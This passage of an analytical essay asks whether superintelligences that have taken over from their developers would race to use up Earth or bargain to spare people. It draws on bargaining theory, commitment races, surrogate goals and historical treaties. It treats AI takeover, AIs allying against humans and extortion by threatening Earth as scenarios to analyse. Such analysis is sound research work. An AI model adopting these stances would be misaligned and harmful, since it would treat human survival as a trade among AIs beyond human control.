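The same reasoning applies to two AIs that have kept their word and moved into space. If one doubles its industry every 30 days and the other every 45, the faster one will hold two thirds of the total after 90 days. If an AI's chance of winning a war equals its share of industry, the slower one's chance will have fallen from a half to a third. By Powell's condition, the slower one would do better to attack at the start if war would destroy less than a seventh of what the two have. If it didn't want a war, it could still break the deal by going back to Earth's factories while it had a chance of keeping up. An AI could therefore break the deal on the first day because it feared falling behind later.

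But power would shift by only about a fifth of a percentage point a day. If the AIs could renegotiate every day, the slower AI would lose more from a war that destroyed even one percent than from any single day's decline, so it would do better to accept slightly worse terms each time. Powell finds the same pattern when states bargain over territory that is itself a source of strength. They never fight if each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, but they may fight over a mountain pass that changes it all at once. Earth could be either kind of territory. Letting a rival reopen one mine would probably change the balance little, but handing over the world's chip factories might change it all at once.

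An AI may also gain power suddenly by inventing something. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to conflict between people and AI, and argues that sudden gains in capability would make bargains hard to trust. He suggests capping those gains. Two superintelligences would have the same problem with each other's discoveries, but a cap on research would be much harder to check than a ban on mining.

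In another remedy Fearon mentions, the rising side gives away some of its new strength. Under the old European practice of compensation, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. The faster-growing AI could give the slower one a few of its factories, and by the figures above it would have to keep doing so as long as their growth rates differed.

### Replacing the war with a lottery

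Parties that know the odds of a war might avoid it by drawing lots. According to Fearon, Mafia families have avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell points out that both sides would always prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war and none of the losses from fighting, but they may have no way to commit themselves to the result.

An example from the cryptographer Wei Dai shows what goes wrong. Country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. If they could enforce agreements, they could roll a ten-sided die, let A take over B on nine of the ten faces, and save $2 trillion between them. But suppose that A wins the roll nine times in ten and B honors the result, while A goes to war anyway whenever it loses. The chance that A takes over B is then

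0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

and B's chance of surviving has dropped from 10 percent to 1 percent. B would do better to fight at the outset. If neither side honored a losing roll, the die would change nothing, since they would fight at the same odds whatever it showed. B could instead surrender in return for compensation, but once A had taken over B, it could take the compensation back.

The lottery therefore replaces the war only if the loser has to accept the result. Similarly, if A gives B asteroids in exchange for B staying off Earth, B has to believe that A will leave them alone after A has grown stronger than B.

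### AIs that never wanted to race

The two AIs in the payoff table put the same value on Earth. Suppose instead that A's e is 0.3 and B's is zero. A would keep a deal that B kept, but B does better by using Earth whatever A does. Since A can't save Earth by holding back, it uses Earth too and gets 1/2 instead of 1/3.

Greenblatt argues in the Redwood Research notes that if even a few powerful AIs want fast industrial expansion, it will happen unless the others coordinate with them or actively fight them, even if some of those others don't want expansion or dislike change. An AI that had no use for more resources could accept a third of them and stay out of the race, but it would then have only that third to defend whatever it did care about. The more AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one wants to race.

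In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) considers where a race like this might lead over much longer periods. He imagines colonists whose seeds land at "oases" such as stars, grow there, and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights at an unclaimed oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. If the colonists at the front could multiply from one oasis to the next, some could pull ahead by giving up part of that growth for speed, either leaving earlier or flying farther. This continues until no growth remains to trade away, and on average only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found another. The front then moves at the highest speed that anyone can sustain, whatever the first colonists wanted. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

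In this comparison, Earth's factories, rich ores and forests would be kindling, while the bulk of the planet, which would take far longer to use, would be more like a trunk. Hanson also finds that colonists shaped by such a race would generally not launch seeds until growth at home had slowed. If so, competitors would use up whatever grew fastest in the Solar System before leaving it, and the figures for Earth's existing industry suggest this would include much of Earth.

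However, Hanson's result depends on assumptions that poorly fit the first years of a resource race. Selection needs many generations of colonists with varied goals, while two superintelligences dividing the Solar System are only two parties making plans. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights partly because the leading seeds travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, whereas rivals on Earth and the Moon are little more than a light-second apart. He also leaves coordination among colonies for later work. In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, and the wildfire is what happens if they don't.

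### The argument for failure, premise by premise

The case for expecting an immediate breach needs four premises:

1. Earth is the cheapest place for a competitor to build first.
2. Early gains compound.
3. The injured party can't reverse a breach.
4. No competitor can bind itself in advance.

If all four are true, each AI knows that its rival would gain by breaking the deal, and that if it waits to see what happens, it could lose a third of what it would otherwise have had. Each also knows that a promise changes neither fact, so each breaks the deal without waiting.

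The premise with the best evidence is that industry would be easier to expand on Earth than elsewhere, at least for the first several doublings. But those figures don't account for attacks by a rival. If an AI broke the deal by reopening Earth's factories, they would be at known, fixed sites within range of an equally powerful opponent, which could destroy them using far fewer resources than they were worth. That threat might well deter a breach, but it would do little to protect people if deterrence failed, because the fighting would be on Earth.

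Better probes could make up for a late start in the race for distant galaxies, even though early gains in factories compound. The probes' hardiness may matter more than their number. In Hanson's model, a trillion ordinary probes are worth no more than a million that can penetrate twice as far. By the same arithmetic, an AI that doubled the number of its probes would gain only as much as one that made them 2.6 percent hardier. An industrial lead would still matter a great deal for control of the Solar System, and an AI that loses there may never launch any probes.

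The third premise is too strong. A rival can't undo a breach, but it can respond by using Earth too, and this threat is believable because the rival would rather have a 1/2 share than a 1/3 share. Whether the threat prevents a breach depends on how quickly the rival notices and responds. If it responds after a time t that is short compared with the doubling time D, the lasting gain from the breach is only about 0.17 × t/D. With a doubling time of 30 days and a response after one day, that is 0.6 percent of the total instead of 17 percent, so an AI with an e of 0.01 would keep the deal. Weaker preferences require faster responses. For an AI that valued Earth at one billionth of all resources, the rival would have to respond within about 15 milliseconds. AIs with such weak preferences would need to threaten something worse than using Earth too.

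The fourth premise is the most likely to be wrong. Fearon and Powell take it from relations between states, which have no authority above them to police agreements. A government also can't prove what it will do next year, or rewrite itself so that it has to keep its word. Software might be able to do both, although software that can copy itself in secret might also find it easier to cheat. If each AI could bind itself to stay off Earth for as long as the other did, neither could get the 2/3 in the table. Each would then choose between 1/2 + e and 1/2, and any e large enough to make up for the tiny collective loss would spare Earth.

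## When a bargain would protect Earth and when it would divide it

If both AIs in the payoff table valued a living planet and could make binding commitments, they would spare it. If only one values the planet, the other loses a little by sparing it and has no reason to agree unless somebody compensates it for the loss. Economists use the term "Coasean bargain", after Ronald Coase, for a voluntary deal like this, in which the parties settle a harm that one does to another.

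Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, starts with a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbor's fields. The first steer destroys one ton of crops a year, the second another two tons and the third another three, and a ton sells for $1. Suppose a third steer would earn the rancher $2. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the rancher won't add the third steer, because it would cost $3 in compensation. If the law doesn't, the farmer can offer the rancher $2.50 to give up the steer, which would leave both better off. The herd stops at two either way, and the law determines only who pays whom.

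Coase also objects to treating the rancher as the culprit. Restraining the cattle saves crops but means less meat, so protecting either side harms the other, and the aim should be to avoid the greater harm. For Earth, this comparison looks very one-sided, since a month's delay would deprive the AIs of one part in 60 billion of what they could reach, while people could lose everything. But a bargain reflects only the losses of its participants and anyone they care about.

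The argument depends on conditions that Galiani restates in *AI at Your Side*: both parties can negotiate, the law is clear about who holds the right, and making and enforcing a deal costs nothing. Coase knew that these conditions rarely hold. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side is keeping to it, and the expense often prevents deals that would have benefited everyone. Superintelligences would probably negotiate easily. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that their transaction costs would be extremely small compared with the gains from trade, and suggests that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. The rest of this section mostly assumes that deals would be easy to make and enforce, because a bargain could fail to protect Earth even if every AI kept its word.

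### Three AIs, one of which values Earth

Three equally powerful AIs, A, B and C, are dividing up the reachable universe. A values a living Earth at a thousandth of all resources, and B and C don't value it at all. To spare it, they would together have to give up a billionth of all resources, split equally among them.

With Ord's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies, A, B and C would together have to give up 20 galaxies to protect Earth, or just under 7 each. A would give up as many as 20 million to keep Earth alive. If A gives B and C 1,000 galaxies each, they each end up more than 990 ahead, and A has given up about 2,007 of its nearly 7 billion. Giving each of the other two any number of galaxies between 7 and about 10 million would leave all three better off.

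In general, a group that can make binding deals has something to gain by sparing Earth if

e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ > c

where each e is the value that one member puts on a living Earth and c is the joint cost, all measured as shares of total resources.

A could be much weaker than its rivals and still do this. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that compromises are necessarily weighted by power, since each party's share depends roughly on its chance of winning a fight. An AI with 1 percent of the power that was willing to give up a thousandth of its resources for this purpose could offer 10,000 times what the parties would jointly lose by sparing Earth. With a millionth of the power, it could offer just enough to match that loss.

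A would have to offer C more if C were impatient. If C discounted the future at 5 percent a year, a month's delay would lose it 0.4 percent of its third, or about 0.0014 of everything, by its own valuation. That is more than A's entire thousandth. Galaxies would also be poor compensation for C, since most of them lie billions of years away. But Forethought lists differences in patience among the reasons to trade. A could give C some output from the first few years in return for some of C's galaxies, provided that this didn't leave A too weak to defend itself.

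The payments in this example can make B and C willing to sign, but none would be large enough to stop cheating, so something else has to make them comply. If C kept doubling every 30 days while A and B stopped growing, its share of everything would rise from a third to a half in a month. That gain, a sixth of everything, is over 160 times the most that A would pay for Earth.

### Ending the race without saving Earth

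If A didn't exist, B and C could still gain from an agreement. Each might be devoting a lot of resources to defenses, rushing to build factories that it would rather build well, or fighting the other over mines. They could end all of this by dividing the continents between them and building more slowly, but they would still use Earth.

B and C might even limit the damage by agreeing on a ceiling for waste heat, since hot surroundings make it harder to cool machines, but they would set it to suit the machines. A ceiling that let the surface warm by 50 degrees Celsius would kill people even if both sides always complied. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, it would permit about 210 watts per square meter, five times the amount that warms the surface by nearly 12 degrees.

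| | AIs can't make binding deals | AIs can make binding deals |
|---|---|---|
| Together, they value a living Earth at less than the joint cost | They race and ruin it | They use it up in an orderly way |
| Together, they value it at more than the joint cost | They will probably race anyway | They spare it, with payments if needed |

An AI without rivals could wait a million years before touching Earth and lose only about 0.02 percent of what it could reach. A group of AIs could do the same if its members trusted each other to wait. But an indifferent AI or group wouldn't wait even a week. Soares and Christiano argued over whether an AI with a free choice would spare people, and a working agreement raises the same question about the group as a whole.

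Without an agreement, each additional AI is a further danger to Earth, because one that insists on racing can be enough to ruin it. But a binding agreement makes each additional AI another chance to save Earth, since it can be enough for one of them to value it. Forethought makes a similar point about moral trade among people, which is less likely to lead to a very good future if only a few people hold power, because those few may not include anyone with the right views.

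An AI that wants Earth for something else could be a bigger obstacle than an indifferent one. Suppose B wants to replace the people on Earth with improved versions of its own design, and values this at two thousandths of all resources. B would then outbid A. Forethought compares two people who care about worshipping different gods with a third who mostly cares about the environment. Each worshipper has more to gain by trading with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper. Similarly, A's easiest deal is with an AI that has no interest in Earth. A might still satisfy B by giving it another planet, unless B insisted on Earth.

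A party that values Earth might also settle for a substitute. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to keep ecosystems as they are, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. With an even chance of total victory, each side expects 50 points out of 100. If they compromise by removing the animals that the ecologists care about least, and perhaps adding robot animals or simulated wilderness, each might get 60 points for certain. But A would have little reason to accept a simulated Earth when keeping the real one takes only a millionth of the resources it is willing to give up. Greenblatt thinks uploads might need only a trillionth of resources, so a substitute would be much more tempting to an AI that valued Earth at barely more than the resources the parties would jointly give up to protect it.

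### What could make Earth valuable to an AI

An AI might care about people, or living things, because of its training. Nearly everything that today's AI systems learn from involves human beings, so some regard for them could survive even in a system whose goals otherwise went wrong. But that regard might take a form that people would not welcome. For example, an AI might prefer creatures that constantly praise it to the people who exist now.

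It also matters whether an AI's concern for humans grows with its resources. A reader of Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 unit and each star it puts to its own use as a gain of 1,000. Eight billion deaths would then be as bad as losing 8 million stars. The reader assumes that such an AI would slow its expansion to avoid them, but Ord's figures suggest that it would accept a delay of only about 14 minutes. A year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or some 300 billion stars if each galaxy has 100 billion, so the AI would lose 8 million stars in those 14 minutes. Because the universe is so big, an AI that cared by a fixed amount, however large it sounded, could decide that sparing Earth meant giving up too much. Greenblatt has in mind an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources however much it owned. He thinks this is a natural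 way to care, since even people who think in terms of total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

Scientific interest is another possible motive. Earth is the only known example of evolution producing a technological species, and an AI that expected to meet aliens might want to study it. But the AI could scan the planet, keep samples and simulate the rest. Once it had a good enough record, Earth itself would be worth much less to it.

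An AI might also expect others to compensate it for sparing Earth. Greenblatt includes trade with aliens that it might meet later, and acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. When a reader asked how much of his estimate rested on trade, he guessed 60 percent, with 40 percent resting on the AI's own preferences, but said he didn't really know. The trading partners would need unusual preferences. The same reader who described the AI with the stars thinks that many aliens would have to be so sad about the loss of humans in particular that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it. The aliens might also be content with stored copies, which an AI could make before it destroyed everything else.

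Finally, an AI that couldn't tell whether its world was real or a simulation might spare Earth in case whoever ran the simulation rewarded mercy. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a 2007 message board post by Rolf Nelson, and mentions Soares's opposing view that decision theory won't save us. If sparing Earth took only a billionth of the AIs' combined resources, even a remote chance of a decent reward would be enough. But an AI might be able to tell that its world was real, or might find it just as plausible that an observer would reward something else. Yudkowsky and Soares treat all such hopes as niche scenarios in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It*.

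Greenblatt puts numbers on the whole argument in what he calls low-effort notes for Redwood Research. If AIs take over against their developers' intentions, he thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, can't coordinate in a race, or never get around to acting on it. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that they have a small motive and it is enough. He thinks there is perhaps a 30 percent chance of a motive stronger than a thousandth, which is what A has in the example. The reader puts the chance that AIs care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent: 1 percent through their own preferences, 1 percent through trade with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5 to 10 percent through aliens.

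These guesses give a rough upper limit on how much a bargain could help. On Greenblatt's numbers, in about 17 percent of takeovers the AIs have a small motive to save people but fail to do so, and an agreement could help only where racing caused the failure. With the reader's numbers and the same 20 percent failure rate, the figure is 2 or 3 percent. In most of the other bad outcomes, none of the AIs that could bargain wants to save Earth. But both sets of numbers include takeovers by a single AI, and racing would presumably cause a larger share of the failures where several AIs shared power.

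Having more AIs would help only with motives that vary among them. If each AI had an independent 1 percent chance of caring about people for its own reasons, the chance that at least one would care would be 3 percent with three AIs and 63 percent with a hundred. But AIs trained on the same data by the same methods would be far from independent. And if no aliens are willing to pay, having more AIs wouldn't change that.

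### Who holds the first right to Earth

In the example with the rancher, the herd is the same whoever holds the right. Similarly, Earth survives whether A, B and C may each use it freely or only with everyone's consent, and only the payments differ. If each may use it freely, A pays the others to stay away. If everyone must consent, B and C would have to buy A's permission. They could gain less than a billionth of all resources by using Earth, and A would want a thousandth, so they wouldn't make an offer that A would accept.

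People are in a different position because their outcome depends on whether the AIs recognize them as Earth's owners. If the AIs did, they would have to buy Earth from people, most of whom wouldn't sell the only place they can live at any price. If the AIs didn't, people would have to buy Earth from them. The joint cost of 20 galaxies is small for a civilization that spans galaxies, but people couldn't pay it, and the AIs could take whatever people offered. Coase's result holds for businesses because they can pay about as much to keep a right as they would accept to give it up. For someone whose life depends on the right, the amount they would accept can be almost infinitely larger than the amount they can pay.

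People hold legal title to nearly all of Earth's land and were there first, but being first doesn't always settle who has the right. Coase gives the example of a London confectioner who had used one of his mortars for more than 60 years when a doctor built a consulting room against his kitchen wall. The court ordered the confectioner to stop the noise. A right exists when those with power enforce it. Coase also warns that without some initial assignment of rights "there can be no market transactions to transfer and recombine them," so AIs that disagreed about who had a claim on Earth might have trouble bargaining, though they could settle those claims among themselves without asking anyone else.

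*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives reasons to expect that such AIs would side with each other against people. AIs that had agreed on how to divide the cosmos would not want to bring in another party seeking a share. They could also exchange many rounds of offers in the time it took people to make one. The essay compares people to a pre-industrial tribe that tries to play two colonizing nations against each other. One nation finds the tribe's offer attractive, but the two nations meet far more often than either meets the tribe. Each learns of the scheme, and the rival nation makes the first a better offer than the tribe could have thought of.

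The first reason seems weaker than the second. If compromises are weighted by power, a party with almost none would receive almost nothing, so the AIs would give up little by admitting people to the talks, and people wouldn't gain much from being there. In a comment on the essay, a critic argues that AIs with partly human-friendly goals would form a natural coalition around human interests, much as the Allies in the Second World War rallied around democracy. That could well happen, but only if some powerful AIs were already partly friendly. People would then be safe because those AIs were on their side, whether or not people took part in the talks themselves.

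### Colonial partition and the fur seals

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, expects rival AIs to treat people much as European powers treated the peoples they colonized. Those powers fought each other constantly, yet divided Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. He imagines a Native American prophet whose advice to the tribe would have been disastrously wrong. The prophet tells them to register as a nation, sign treaties and benefit from the laws that keep peace among Europeans.

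The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 fits the analogy well. Fourteen powers agreed on rules for claiming African coasts, and no African state south of the Sahara took part. But "more or less peacefully" understates the conflict between colonial powers. Britain and France fought the Seven Years' War partly over North America and India, and they nearly went to war over Fashoda in Sudan in 1898.

Colonizers usually wanted people's labor or taxes, which gave them a reason to keep those people alive, whereas superintelligences with robots would need neither. But colonies made up a large part of what European powers could hope to gain, while Earth is a tiny part of what AIs could reach, so even a slight objection from one AI might count for more than strong objections did in Berlin.

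Siam, now Thailand, shows that rivals sometimes leave a place alone without caring about the people in it. In 1896, Britain and France each agreed not to send troops into the country's central river basin without the other's consent. Siam lost outlying territories to both but stayed independent, partly because neither empire wanted the other on its border. Two AIs might keep each other off Earth for the same reason if its factories could shift the balance of power between them. But this protection would be fragile, because the AIs could also remove the danger by destroying the factories, and Earth wouldn't need to stay habitable to serve as a buffer zone.

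A more hopeful precedent comes from the North Pacific. Fur seals spend most of the year at sea and come ashore to breed on a few islands. According to NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, the United States leased hunting rights on its islands to a single company and declared the eastern Bering Sea closed to sealers from every nation. Sealers from other countries kept hunting in open water and decimated the herd. They killed many pregnant females, and the race was also wasteful because many of the seals they shot sank or escaped wounded.

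Under *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* (1911), the United States, Russia, Japan and Great Britain, which signed for Canada, banned sealing at sea in the North Pacific north of the thirtieth parallel. Countries with breeding islands could keep killing seals there but had to share the skins. If the Americans took 10,000, they owed 1,500 each to Canada and Japan. They also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance. In most years when the Americans banned killing altogether, they owed Canada and Japan a further $10,000 each, so neither country lost all its income from seals if the herd needed rest. The four countries closed their ports to sealing ships and their markets to uncertified skins, and any of their navies could seize a ship that broke the ban.

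Scott Barrett, in *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, says the treaty succeeded because it banned sealing at sea, redistributed the catch, enforced participation and compliance, and deterred newcomers. What Is Missing?'s *northern fur seals timeline* estimates that the herd on the American islands recovered from about 216,000 in 1912 to about 1.5 million some forty years later. It also helped that few countries were involved. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* concludes that a few countries should be able to gain a lot by cooperating, though they may not manage it, while a large number can sustain cooperation only when they have little to gain. Three superintelligences would therefore probably be better placed to cooperate than thousands.

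The treaty resembles the deal A offers to B and C. It paid states to stop a race and kept paying them for as long as they stayed out. Trade bans would work less well against AIs than against sealers, who needed buyers for sealskins, because an AI that mined Earth could use the metal itself.

However, the treaty protected seals mainly as a supply of skins. For its last ten years, it required Russia and Japan to kill at least 5 percent of the seals on their islands each year, up to a limit based on the number of young males. The signatories' greed was enough to save the species because a living herd produces more skins every year. A living Earth doesn't produce more steel or computing power than an industrial one, so the same greed would lead AIs to use it up. The United States stopped commercial killing on its main breeding islands only in 1984, according to the government page *northern fur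 seal*.

The treaty also made an exception for indigenous coastal peoples, who had no part in signing it. They could go on hunting at sea, but only from canoes carrying at most five people, without engines or firearms, and never under contract to anyone else. These limits let them keep an old way of life but shut them out of the modern trade, and the signatories gave up almost nothing by allowing the exception. An agreement among indifferent AIs could contain a similar clause for humanity, if somebody thought it worth including.

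### A commons or a single owner

A could ask for Earth as part of its own share instead of paying B and C to help keep the planet as a protected commons. Coase points out that a landowner with a large estate can decide where the cattle go and where the crops grow without negotiating with anyone. Single ownership works best where contracts are hard to write, and his example is a contract specifying how much smell or noise a neighbor may make. A contract to spare Earth would be at least as hard to write, since it would need limits on heat, shade and mining. If A owned the planet, it could set those limits itself and change them when it learned more.

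But B and C would be handing over the world's existing industry. If A used it while they started over on the Moon, A might end up with nearly everything. So they would agree to A owning Earth only if A gave up using it for industry, and they would want to check that it had. A would still need a contract about sunlight, because B and C would have to leave a gap in their solar collectors. A's ownership would therefore differ less from a commons than it first appears.

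The choice between sole ownership and a commons would matter more if A changed or disappeared. As sole owner, A could sell Earth to B or lose it in a war. In a commons that needed unanimous consent to reopen, A could still sell its consent, but B and C would also have to agree to each other's use of the planet. If A were destroyed, however, B and C would have no reason to keep giving up even a billionth of their resources for Earth, and under either arrangement they could agree to divide it the same day.

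## How talks over the terms could fail

Even if A and B would keep any deal they signed, they could fail to sign one because many different deals would suit them both. Take the earlier example without C, so that A and B have 10 billion galaxies each, sparing Earth takes about 10 from each, and A would give up to 20 million to spare it. Any payment from A to B between 10 galaxies and almost 20 million leaves both better off. A wants to pay close to 10, B wants close to 20 million, and nothing in the situation determines which amount in between they should choose. If they never agree on one, B builds on Earth.

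Dividing all of space raises the same difficulty with far more at stake, because both sides would prefer any of a wide range of splits to the kind of war Fearon describes. If Earth's protection were one clause in a treaty about everything else, it would fail whenever the treaty failed.

### Rival ideas of fairness

The best-known rule for picking a number comes from the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It chooses the deal that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible, with each gain measured from the disagreement point. If A pays x million galaxies, and we ignore the 20 galaxies that sparing Earth takes, the product is

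(20 − x) × x

which is largest at x = 10. Each side then gains 10 million. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It wastes nothing, it treats parties in identical positions identically, it gives the same answer whatever units each party uses for its gains, and removing options that it wouldn't have chosen makes no difference to it.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of conditions leads to a different rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose B wants only galaxies near its own, and A has 12 million of those. The most A could gain is still 20 million, but the most B could gain is 12 million. Nash's rule still sets the price at 10 million, because B's preference rules out only prices above 12 million, which the rule would not have chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky's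 rule lowers the price to 7.5 million, which gives each side 62.5 percent of the most it could gain.

B would probably call Nash's rule fair, and A would prefer the other rule. A and B may each have adopted a rule long before they met, or their developers may have trained it into them, so they may not split the difference as two hagglers would.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives 4 to one player and 1 to the other, and the second gives 2 to each. A player that wants the largest total prefers the 4–1 split, and a player that wants to help whoever is worse off prefers 2–2. A player that follows Nash's rule would toss a coin between them. Learning programs that cooperate well in a prisoner's dilemma failed to cooperate in games like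 this when they followed different ideas of fairness. Programs that could switch between ideas did significantly better, but a stubborn rival can exploit that flexibility.

The parties may also disagree about what would happen without a deal, which Nash's rule takes as given. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would prevent a crash, but if each driver is sure the other would give way, both will expect to do worse by agreeing to it. Even a driver who isn't sure has a reason to pretend to be.

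### What each side hides

Superintelligence A doesn't know how much superintelligence B would lose by sparing Earth. If B is patient, it loses about 10 galaxies. If B discounts the future at 5 percent a year, the month's delay from sparing Earth is as bad for it as losing 40 million galaxies. Suppose A values a living Earth at 50 million galaxies. If A offers 40 million, B accepts either way and A gains 10 million. If A offers 1,000, only a patient B accepts, but A then gains nearly 50 million. A therefore does better with the low offer if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that B is patient. If B is impatient, it refuses the low offer and builds on Earth, although both would have gained if A had offered 45 million. A could promise to raise its offer after a refusal, but then a patient B would refuse too.

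The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure removes this problem entirely. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know their own valuation but not the other's. If the two valuations could fall anywhere in overlapping ranges, neither side can be forced to trade, and no outsider contributes money, then every procedure sometimes misses a trade that would have benefited both.

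If everyone knows that A values Earth at a million galaxies or more, and that B would lose at most a thousand by sparing it, a fixed transfer of 10,000 galaxies from A to B always works, and neither side needs to know anything else. Private information is therefore a serious obstacle only if some party might be very impatient, or if A might value Earth at barely more than the others would lose by sparing it.

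Hidden military strength is more dangerous. Suppose A offers B a share of the stakes to avoid a war that would destroy a tenth of the stakes for each side. B has a 30 percent chance of winning if it is weak and a 70 percent chance if it is strong, so a weak B accepts any offer of at least 20 percent, while a strong B requires at least 60 percent. If A thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that B is strong, offering 20 percent gives A an average of 74 percent of the stakes, compared with 40 percent if it offers 60. A therefore makes the low offer, with a 10 percent chance that B is strong and goes to war.

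A strong B would like to prove its strength, but doing so may destroy its advantage. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country with a weak point in one of two places. Its rival won't risk a sneak attack without knowing which place is weak, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Inspectors who came to count the army would also find the weak point. So a strong country keeps them out, and war can follow even though the country could have proved its strength.

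DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side disclose its secrets only to a rival that has already bound itself not to exploit them. They prove that parties that can do this can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could get if the others tried to punish it. This removes the obstacle of secrecy, provided that each side can check how the other has bound itself. But many outcomes qualify, so the parties still have to choose one. An AI with a secret weapon might also give too much away just by admitting that it had something to disclose.

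### Racing to commit first

A driver playing Chicken can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AIs might bargain this way if they choose only by expected consequences. He calls such agents both "bullies" and "cowards" because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats. If B binds itself to refuse anything below 19 million galaxies, A's best response is to give it 19 million. If A binds itself never to give more than 1,000, B's best response is to accept 1,000. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.

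If both commit without knowing about the other's commitment, A will pay at most 1,000 and B will take no less than 19 million, so they can't make a deal that was worth 20 million to A. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

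Kokotajlo argues that a superintelligence's foresight may not prevent this, because AIs may commit while they are still young and not very wise. An AI that waits to think carefully risks letting another commit first. The ability to rewrite itself could help an AI keep a promise, but it would also let the AI lock in a terrible threat. Kokotajlo describes his claims as "weakly held", though he later came to think the problem was among the most important to work on.

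DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives an example in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. They could promise to back down if the demands conflict, but that promise gives a rival a reason to demand more, so each AI might prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

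An essay from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that superintelligences have no need to hurry. An AI has to commit before it reads the other's commitment, but it can avoid looking until it has thought the matter through. Each would then guess at a fair division and demand about half. The essay adds a rule that limits the damage if the demands overlap. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves over, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short. If both demand d percent of a pie, each ends up with

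200 − 3d

percent. Demands of 51 percent leave each side with 47, so a small overlap destroys only 6 percent of the pie. But the same formula leaves each with only 20 percent if both demand 60, and nothing at all if both demand two thirds or more. The rule therefore works only if both sides guess well.

By 13 April the essay's author had lowered the estimate that the solution would work to 75 percent, because an AI might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later the author noted a possibly fatal flaw. An AI could gain by adding an exception to its commitment, to yield to any rival that made itself immovable without knowing about the exception. Yielding then avoids a collision and can't have encouraged the rival to become immovable. But if enough AIs reason this way, making oneself immovable becomes advantageous again. The author still thinks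 the rule would stop a small overlap from growing into a disaster. Kokotajlo has also become fairly optimistic that AIs will handle these conflicts better than people do, but not optimistic enough to stop working on them.

### Threats against Earth

So far, B has wanted Earth for its own use. Now suppose that B has no use for Earth and would leave it alone if A didn't care about it. If destroying Earth would take 1 million galaxies' worth of effort, B can threaten to do it unless A pays. If they fail to agree, A loses 20 million and B loses 1 million, so Nash's rule looks for the largest value of

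(20 − x) × (x + 1)

and sets the price at 9.5 million. B gets almost as much for a threat as it would get for giving up something it wanted. A might decide to pay for real sacrifices and never for threats, but B could claim that it had wanted Earth's ore all along.

Valuing Earth becomes a weakness because a rival could extort an AI that cares about Earth by threatening it, but could not extort an indifferent AI this way. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI might change its own goals to bargain better or resist blackmail. Competition could therefore remove the motive to protect Earth. But an AI that cares about Earth has a strong reason not to make this change, because although it would end the threats, it would also leave nobody willing to make concessions when a rival wanted to build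 there.

A could instead commit never to give in. If B knows this before it makes a threat, it has nothing to gain by spending a million galaxies' worth of effort. If B has already committed to carrying out its threat, or doesn't believe A, it destroys Earth and neither side gains anything.

A different remedy tries to make a failed threat harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a surrogate goal in 2017. A would adopt an extra goal, such as keeping a lifeless moon intact, and care about it at least as much as about Earth. If destroying the moon takes B no more effort than destroying Earth, B can threaten the moon and expect the same concession. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, people survive because B destroys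 the moon instead of Earth.

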